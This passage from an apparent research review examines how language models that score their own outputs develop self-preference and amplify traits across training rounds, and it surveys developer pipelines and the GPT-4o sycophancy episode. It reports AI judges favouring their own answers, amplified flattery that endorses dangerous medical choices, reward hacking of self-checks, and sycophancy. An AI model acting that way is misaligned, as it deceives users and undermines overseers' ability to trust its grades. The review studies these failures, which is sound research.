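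When the answers were divided into quarters by perplexity, the ratio in the most predictable quarter, across nine open models, was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medical conversations. Perplexity therefore doesn't seem to account for the bias in programming, but hardly any bias remained in the medical conversations. The matching is rough, however, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. Too few of them fall into the higher-perplexity quarters for a reliable comparison there.

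Recognition predicted the ratio better in the programming problems. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it didn't recognise.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 pre-written sentences. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen each one. The models differed enough in their choices that a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

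That estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges, the same analysis gives 0.18 points, but the effect is not significant when the bias is allowed to differ between judges. Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against familiarity, but they did not measure perplexity. A model may favour certain story elements without assigning especially high probability to the sentences that describe them, so the experiment is better evidence about shared taste than about likelihood.

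Labels had a much clearer effect. A set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as the judge's own selection than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of its true source. Telling a model during training that it is grading its own earlier answer could introduce this bias even if the answer's wording has no influence.

Another way to separate familiarity from quality is to compare answers across languages, since the same answer can be written in a language the judge knows well or one it knows poorly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. In a detailed analysis of one judge, the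 correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Language affected the judge's preference even when the perplexity gap was the same, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

The measured correlation may understate the role of perplexity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the answers to match each judge's style before measuring perplexity, and they note that errors in this step could weaken the correlation. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages, because a tokenizer may split a word in one language into many more pieces than its equivalent in another.

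### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can also overrate a related model's answer simply because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a score that builds on an older formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

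The older version counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to account for which wrong answers the models favour and how much probability the models assign to them.

In one study, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models with errors similar to their own. After adjusting for each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama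 model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

If an answer contains an error that the judge model would also make, the judge won't catch it, and neither will a second judge prone to the same error. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Pombal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming tests that every model had failed, where judges agreed more often than chance on which failures to wrongly mark as passes.

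Any self-preference would matter even in the strongest models, because people still do some work better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. A model that favoured its own output when choosing its training data for tasks like these would pass over better human examples.

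### From a judge's verdict to a likelihood score

A model gives a verdict by reading the instructions and both answers, then assigning probabilities to words such as "A" and "B", whereas a likelihood score is the probability it assigns to the answer itself. A model can therefore judge an answer to be good even if it would almost never write it. Verdicts can also have biases that likelihoods lack, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

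A raw likelihood score favours probable text by definition, so the only open question is how far probability departs from quality. The log-probabilities that Awuni and colleagues recorded give direct evidence on this. On average, they were 0.69 per token higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, which makes the text about twice as probable per token. Differences in quality between the answers can't explain this gap, because every judge compared every pair, so the same-family and cross-family averages cover the same answers in the same proportions.

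Over 100 tokens, that gap adds up to 69 nats. A rule that ranks answers by raw likelihood should therefore favour related models' text far more consistently than the judges, who gave it an average advantage of 6.7 points. This matters most for datasets that mix answers from several models. WPO, which weights pairs by likelihood, is designed to favour text resembling the policy's own, so the question for WPO is whether the better fit is worth the loss of outside influence.

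If the policy writes both answers in a pair, neither has an advantage because of where it came from. It then matters whether the policy's more probable answers are also its better ones, which depends on the task. In the sharpening experiments on mathematics, more probable answers tended to be the correct ones, but Llama initially ranked most of the harmlessness pairs in the wrong order.

The evidence applies least well to filters that use the reward gap g. Chen, Wang and colleagues found self-preference in models before any preference training, and g mostly leaves out biases that predate that training. A filter such as Selective DPO would inherit self-preference only to the extent that preference training had strengthened it, and none of these studies measured that.

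The mathematical analysis of self-rewarding models uses log-probability as a proxy for a prompted grade. The studies of judges found a modest link between perplexity and verdicts, which suggests that this proxy exaggerates the feedback. Suppose the grade adds only a tenth of the log-probability to the reward. In the earlier example with β = 1, the log-odds then grow by 10% per round instead of doubling, and after four rounds the favoured response has a probability of 57% instead of 96%. An outside reward would reverse the trend if it favoured the other response by just over 0.02, compared with just over 0.20 before. A tenth is only an illustration, because the experiments with judges don't provide a value for this formula.

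## Experiments that repeat the loop over several rounds

The theory of self-scoring predicts that a policy's existing preferences will get stronger with every round, but the main result of the best-known early experiment with a real language model was a rise in its benchmark scores.

### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair. DPO on about 4,000 such pairs produced the second model, which then generated about 7,000 pairs to train the third.

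The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% for the first model to 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third. The models also seemed to become better graders. Their rankings of answer pairs matched people's 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4% and 81.7%. These gains are small, but they are evidence that a model can train on its own grades without becoming a worse judge.

The models also showed signs of drift. The average answer more than doubled in length over the three models, and the judge, GPT-4, may have favored longer answers. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions, while scores on several other benchmarks barely changed. A separate model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints during each DPO run to decide when to stop, so the loop was not fully closed. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary because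 they ran only three iterations in a single setting and did not evaluate safety.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the procedure on the smaller Llama 3 8B. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four iterations, so longer answers do not explain all of the gain. The fourth iteration added only 0.6 percentage points. A version that also trained the model's grading, using its own judgments of its grades, reached 39.4%.

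Win rates can hide the growth of a particular bias, so some later experiments tracked specific biases from round to round.

### Planting a trait and following it

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted traits in models by training each on a small set of examples. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Each set showed one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, cynicism about humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. Each seeded model then produced training data for the next model, and so on.

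After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Writing s for the average score, Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge 15,$$

where M_j is the model after cycle j. In other words, the trait had to be at least 15 points above the seeded model's level in some cycle from the fourth onwards. This threshold keeps out most of the noise in the scoring, but a trait that gained two points a cycle for six cycles would not count.

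In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it to imitate the previous model's answers, so only text passed from one cycle to the next. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and with enough data one of them stayed level for 20 cycles. Growth was the exception, and it was sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 generated ones, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

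Roe and colleagues then reran several of the settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random choices. Starting from the same seeded model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again. When they also retrained the seeded model, only one of 170 did. The second figure makes amplification look rarer than it is, because many of the retrained models probably never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, the score rose from around 5 with 14 seed examples to around 40 with 16 and above 80 with 18.

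The next experiments used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate a future in which models learn from web pages that earlier models wrote. Roe and colleagues ran 270 trials with three of the traits and four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and 12 of the trials showed amplification. In the largest model, misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Amplified models often became incoherent, and the superstitious one ended up writing little except lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, since nobody would deploy such a model. But in the runs where flattery grew, the models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

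### Preference training that carries its weights forward

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, which they tested with four of the traits on a single 4-billion-parameter model. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings. Growth was strong for the mystical tone, moderate for cynicism and minimal for misalignment. The judge still rated most of these models as fairly coherent, though in some runs their sentences became very short.

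The range of plausible next words usually widened as a trait grew, so the models were not simply concentrating on their most probable response. A policy does concentrate in this way under the power update that Fu and colleagues analyse.

When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The DPO loss helps to explain why, and shows that the protection has limits. If training on these pairs reached its exact optimum, the new policy π_j would satisfy

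$$\log\frac{\pi_j(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

Here π_0 is the original model, and π_start is the checkpoint where the cycle starts, which is also the reference model. At β = 0.1, the log-odds difference between the policy and the original model would grow tenfold per cycle with restarts and elevenfold without them, so restarting would hardly help.

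Real training stops long before that point. With 40 to 160 pairs and two pairs per update, each cycle made only 20 to 80 updates. Suppose that a cycle this short can raise the log-odds of a trait by at most 0.3, and that the original model shows the trait in 20% of answers. If every cycle restarts from the original model, the rate can never exceed about 25%. If the weights carry forward, it can reach 60% after six cycles. Roe and colleagues found one exception, in which restarted models showed some growth, and it fits this explanation. It occurred with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, which let the model move further, and the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

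The main limitation is that Roe and colleagues built in the preference for the newest model's output, to represent users who consistently prefer recent models. No likelihood score or real user chose the labels, so the experiment shows what happens if such a preference exists, but not whether self-scoring would create one.

Implicit reward could produce the labels that Roe and colleagues imposed. When the original model is the reference, implicit reward must on average be higher for the newest model's responses, which have gained probability, than for the original's. A developer who used it to compare responses from the two models would therefore tend to label the newest model's as better. This argument doesn't directly apply to the bootstrapping method of Chen and colleagues, because both responses there come from the newest model.

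### When the users change along with the model

A deployed model can also influence who keeps using it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, where "performative" means that a model's deployment changes the data it later learns from. They divided the prompts into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and reduced the disadvantaged group's share each round, as if poorly served users were leaving. The model trained on its own answers to these prompts.

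One of the three tasks was to continue news articles. Left-leaning articles were the disadvantaged group, and their share fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The model was then given a balanced set of 1,000 articles to continue, and a classifier measured how many of the continuations leaned right. The table gives the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. In the control runs, the mix of articles shifted in the same way, but the model trained on real articles instead of its own text.

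| Training text | Starting point of each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | Previous model | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Model's own text | Previous model | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Real articles | Base model | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Model's own text | Base model | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

Training the model on its own text moved it further to the right than the changing mix of articles did alone. After three rounds, the difference was 11.6 points when the weights carried forward and 4.0 when each round restarted from the base model. The text also became less coherent, which may have made the classifier less reliable, since Wang and colleagues trained it on human-written articles.

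The simulated loss of users seems to have mattered less than the training on synthetic text. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when left-leaning prompts became rarer, and to 74.6% when the proportion of left-leaning prompts stayed fixed and the model received new prompts each round. Reusing the same prompts gave 70.6%.

The growth under restarts appears to contradict Roe and colleagues, who found that repeated fine-tuning mostly did not change traits. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a rise of 9 points over three rounds would not count as amplification under their 15-point rule, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Roe and colleagues also cite another group's 2025 study, in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much older model, was repeatedly trained on political articles it had written.

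The second task tested whether models preferred factual answers to creative ones, and this preference grew faster when creative prompts became rarer. However, the shifts were small, because the original scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6 and Wang and colleagues stretched them to fill the whole scale.

The third task compared accuracy on school mathematics with accuracy on olympiad problems. The gap shrank over the rounds, but only because overall accuracy fell. If accuracy drops from 80% to 50% on easy problems and from 30% to 20% on hard ones, the gap narrows from 50 points to 30.

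Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. The model writes at least four responses to each prompt, and a scoring rule selects among them, with extra samples from the disadvantaged group. The rule scores each response on its fluency and on whether it is similar enough to a reference text, with similarity weighted three times as heavily. The remedy reduced bias more than four alternatives on the news task and came second on the creative-writing task, where keeping the original human data and all earlier outputs worked better. On the news task, the reference text is the real continuation of the article, so the remedy brings in human writing as well as correcting the balance between groups.

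### Rewarding confidence or the majority answer

Other experiments remove the outside signal entirely. A model tries a mathematics problem several times, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward. Without an answer key, the reward can depend on the model's confidence or on whether an attempt matches the most common answer. Early reports were positive. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding confident output improved reasoning. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) pointed out that a majority-vote reward drives the model towards a single answer, which does harm when that answer is wrong.

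In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) followed such training for longer. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well as a reward based on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the decline. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

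How the model failed depended on the reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole response led the model to write ever shorter answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led it to repeat itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution.

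To see whether this kind of training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another run, they picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems, yet its scores on two sets of competition problems improved.

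*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers became less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong majority answers from the reward stabilised training, which suggests that they caused the drop. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell which answers to remove.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping training at 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more all collapsed. This is surprising, because one would expect a larger dataset to protect against overfitting.

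*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on parameters that affect the answers to many problems at once, for example by making the model favour a certain number or a short format. Training on any problem can change these shared parameters, but it strengthens the answer to a particular problem only when that problem comes up, which is occasional. Doubling the number of problems doubles the time the model takes to become confident in each answer, while a shared bias keeps growing at the same speed. With enough problems, the shared bias overrides the individual answers before the model has settled on them.

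In a simple model with two possible answers and three attempts per problem, the average push towards the majority answer is

$$F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where p is the probability of the favoured answer. The push peaks at 0.096, when p is about 79%. Below that level, problems amplify a shared bias, and above it they dampen it. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(0.096/F(p)\big)},$$

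where p is now the starting probability and λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. The constant 2.6 comes from Ding's simulations. If λ is 0.1, a model that starts at 60% on each problem collapses with more than about 370 problems, and one that starts at 70% can cope with about 1,900. The value of λ is only illustrative, so the resemblance to the threshold that He and colleagues observed isn't evidence for the theory.

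Ding has better evidence from a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions based on the untrained network ranked runs correctly by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. The theory also fits the finding by He and colleagues that a fine-tuned Qwen model, which started out less uncertain, stayed stable while its base version collapsed within 200 steps.

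### Conditions under which loops drift

Carrying weights forward is not enough to cause drift. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it. In their reruns with the hopelessness trait, amplification was slightly less common when the weights carried forward (16 of 30) than when the model was restarted each cycle (20 of 30). Their DPO experiment differed in that each update also pushed the model away from its original behaviour.

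Carrying weights forward also makes a bias harder to remove. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings by fine-tuning it on survey answers, then trained each version again on a balanced set. Supervised fine-tuning brought every version close to neutral, but DPO left most of the original leaning in place. With DPO, the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. The experiment was not a loop, but it suggests that a developer who repeats DPO may have to do more than stop adding biased data.

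An outside signal can keep a DPO loop stable even when the weights carry forward from round to round. In a preliminary experiment on the news task, Wang and colleagues ranked the model's own continuations with a separate detector of incoherent text to build preference pairs. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, while the quality of the text improved. The detector did not score political leaning, so the labels did not consistently favour right-leaning text.

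Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training can amplify a bias that tends to appear in better responses, even when outside annotators do not favour the bias itself.

He and colleagues tested a reward that lies between an outside signal and a model's own confidence. Their model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then check its own attempts. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so the model could catch many of its own mistakes. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Most alignment questions lack such an easy check, since judging whether advice is honest, for example, can be as hard as giving it.

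The same gap between producing and judging matters in self-refinement, where a model repeatedly revises an answer without retraining. A 2024 study by Xu and others, cited by Roe and colleagues, found that self-refinement improved fluency but also strengthened the model's preference for its own writing. A model that learned from its own refined answers might carry this bias into training, but the study is at most indirect evidence about training loops.

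The number of rounds limits what these experiments can show. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three iterations, while scores were still rising. Majority-vote training also looked successful at a similar point, before it declined, so a longer run would have been needed to show whether the improvement would last. More rounds do not always bring drift, though, since supervised fine-tuning remained stable over 20 cycles.

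The effect of the amount of data depends on the type of loop. In the fine-tuning experiments of Roe and colleagues, amplification appeared with a few dozen generated examples per cycle and disappeared with hundreds. One likely reason is that a small sample can contain too much of a trait by chance, and the next model copies the excess. In majority-vote training, only small datasets were safe. A large sample does not guarantee stability in fine-tuning either, since the news experiment still produced drift with 5,000 examples per round.

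## What companies disclose about their own pipelines

Commercial developers train far larger models than the ones in those experiments, and some describe their training in technical reports. The reports confirm that models score training data for themselves and for their successors. The score is usually a grade the model is prompted to give, not a likelihood. None of the developers discussed below reports filtering or weighting preference pairs by the reward gap.

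### Earlier versions of Llama 3 filter data for later ones

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round, people compared answers from two different models and could edit the winning answer, which let them add text that no model would have written. Meta then trained a reward model on their choices. The best recent chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one for supervised fine-tuning. Each round ended with DPO on the newest human comparisons.

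Meta used a Llama 3 checkpoint to help filter Llama 3's fine-tuning data, prompting it to grade each example on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code. An example counted as high quality if it got the top grade or if its reward model score was in the top quarter. The two scores often disagreed, and using both found the most good examples in an internal test. A good example that Llama underrates can still be kept if the reward model scores it highly. However, bad examples are more likely to get through, because one mistaken high score is enough to keep them.

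Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave code examples one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only those with both points. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because this strict filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. This brought difficult material back into the data, but the same judge scored the revised answers, so any flaw in its criteria for good code would have shaped them too.

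Meta also found that training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on code the model had generated did not help and could make it worse. To address this, Meta had Llama write unit tests along with its solutions. A program ran them, and Llama revised whatever failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Running the code provides a signal from outside the model, but a weaker one than it appears, because Llama wrote the tests and could change them when its code failed. If Llama misunderstood the problem, the solution and the test could contain the same mistake.

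Meta comes closest to reporting drift when it remarks that the data in early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. It used hand-written rules to remove or rebalance these examples. Meta gives no frequencies by round, so it is unclear whether these patterns were growing or had been there from the start.

### Models that grade their own answers

Anthropic was an early user of labels from models. In constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward. In 2024 Anthropic described a variant for shaping the character of its assistant, Claude, in which Claude ranked its own answers by how well they matched a list of traits. Researchers wrote the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour, but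 Anthropic published no measurements of bias or drift with the description. Its work on AI feedback has also used human labour. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) thanks workers at the data company Surge AI for most of its data.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses fixed rules to reward correct answers when a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the reward comes from a model that started as a DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint, and DeepSeek-V3 itself also votes on answers. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model chooses the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. The best version of GPT-4o that DeepSeek tested scored 86.7%, and the best Claude model scored 88.7%.

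Voting reduces errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but it makes consistent errors more frequent. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. On a topic where bias cuts the judge's accuracy to 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. As with sharpening, the average score can still rise.

DeepSeek doesn't report how DeepSeek-V3 scores its own answers compared with those of other models. Outside evidence comes from *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of prompting styles in which DeepSeek-V3 scored answers from itself, Qwen and Kimi. Depending on the prompting style, its average scores were 4.92 to 5.00 out of 5 for its own answers and 3.67 to 4.48 for the others. The paper attributes the gap to self-preference, but because DeepSeek-V3 was the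 only judge, the results don't rule out that its answers were better.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built a more complete loop. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that is itself a version of Kimi K2. The critic compares K2's answers in pairs using rubrics, or written grading criteria. Some rubrics express the values that Moonshot wants in an assistant, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns high grades without doing the task well. Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular situations. Unless a rubric is mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its "internal priors", so any bias the critic already has can affect its grades.

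Moonshot's main safeguard is to keep retraining the critic on K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers. The company expects this to improve the critic's judgment on subjective tasks too. That is plausible for factual mistakes in an essay, but a critic could learn to spot faulty algebra without learning to mark down flattery. Moonshot publishes no separate test of whether the improvement carries over.

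K2 also influences which checkable problems it trains on. Moonshot measures how often the fine-tuned model solves each problem and keeps those of moderate difficulty. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule depends on whether the model's answers are correct, so it distinguishes problems the model confidently gets wrong from those it confidently gets right. It still drops both, the first as too hard and the second as too easy.

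### Reports from 2026

Newer pipelines use self-grading more widely. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extends this type of grader from conversation to coding agents, search agents, and the documents and other artefacts the model produces. Where a task's result can be checked, the grade supplements that check. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model can't overfit to one. This helps if the rubrics fail in different ways, but the grader may make the same mistake about an answer under all of them. Moonshot also uses an earlier model to score data for its successor, with Kimi K2 checking K2.5's answers to synthetic visual puzzles.

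For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to check and trained a single network both to answer and to grade answers against rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations and calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no measurement of bias to support this.

DeepSeek argues for sharing one network because better reasoning should make the model a better grader. But an update that makes the model more likely to flatter may also make it grade flattery more leniently. In the simplified mathematical analysis, a bias grew exponentially instead of steadily when the scorer was refreshed after every round. DeepSeek's rubrics and human annotations work against this, but without data on how strongly, the analysis can't predict the outcome.

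DeepSeek-V4 is also the clearest case among these reports of likelihoods serving as the training signal. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, coding and other areas, and then merges their abilities into one student model. The student writes its own responses, and training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the i-th specialist and w_i is that specialist's weight. At each token, the student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary move towards the specialist's. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the student gives the first a probability of 55% while the specialist gives it 90%. The divergence is 0.41, and training raises the student's figure. If both models give it 55%, the divergence is zero and nothing changes.

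This is closest to labelling by likelihood, with related models as the scorers. Training doesn't penalize the student for a bias that it shares with the specialists. The specialists don't learn from the student during this stage, so its errors can't feed back into their scores. But any bias that a specialist acquired from grading its own answers can still pass to the final model.

### Open recipes that use other models' answers

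The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its models, so outsiders can examine what each stage does. Its Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the responses that formed the preference pairs. For much of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers use no judge. They pair an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and label the strong model's answer as chosen. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

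*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines how DPO affected sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, where a model goes along with the user when it shouldn't. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more were multi-turn conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone.

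OLMo 3 did not score these pairs, so its own judgment can't explain the increase. A likely explanation is that DPO teaches the model everything that distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including habits unrelated to quality. Replacing a model's own scores with an outside source therefore doesn't guarantee less bias. Publishing each stage is also useful because it lets anyone compare the model before and after DPO and retrain it on part of the data.

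### The comparison that developers have not published

The table classifies the pipelines by where the model's scores enter. A reward for an answer counts as a label.

| Model | Entry point | Form of the score | Outside signals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Filtering | Prompted grades | Human comparisons and edits, code execution |
| Claude, character training | Labelling | Prompted rankings | Researchers' choice of traits and checks on behaviour |
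| DeepSeek-V3 | Labelling | Prompted votes | Checkable answers, human checks on some fine-tuning data |
| Kimi K2 | Labelling; filtering of problems | Prompted comparisons; success rates | Checkable answers, preference datasets, human-written rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Labelling | Prompted grades; specialists' likelihoods | Checkable answers, rubrics, a few human annotations |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 | None for preference labels | Not applicable | Other models' answers and ratings, checkable answers |

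These disclosures show that these developers use self-scoring in their pipelines. They can't show how it affects a model's biases, because none of these developers has published an otherwise identical model trained without it. Comparing successive models is a poor substitute. DeepSeek-V3 had a length-controlled win rate of 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 50.5% for its predecessor, but it was also almost three times as large and was trained on different data.

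Developers do run such comparisons for other parts of their pipelines. DeepSeek trained an earlier model with and without data from its reasoning model, R1, and reported that the data raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 31.1% to 37.4%. In a similar test of self-grading, a developer would start two runs from one checkpoint, use human labels instead of the model's grades in one, and track a few specific biases in both. Meta trained its model in six rounds and could also have published how often each version flattered users or apologised needlessly.

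### GPT-4o and the influence of user ratings

The best-documented case of feedback changing a deployed model's behaviour had a different cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

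OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

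Changes that are harmless separately can together make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 1 point higher, while user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight to user ratings reduces the lead to 0.1, and moving another 10 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

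By OpenAI's account, the push towards flattery came at least partly from users. Unlike self-scoring, user ratings can reward flattery even if the model initially has no preference for it. There was still a feedback loop in a looser sense, since users rated ChatGPT's answers and those ratings helped train the next version. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the main signal was or whether a model produced any of the others, so self-scoring may also have contributed.

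The failure to catch the problem is relevant to both kinds of loop. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that those ratings were the problem.

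## Tests of ways to weaken the loop

Several research groups have tested changes that might stop a model's scores from reinforcing its own habits. Some changes add information from outside the loop, while others make the model rely less on its latest scores. Most tests measured win rates or accuracy on standard tasks, which can rise even if a particular bias remains.

### Mixing in the original preference data

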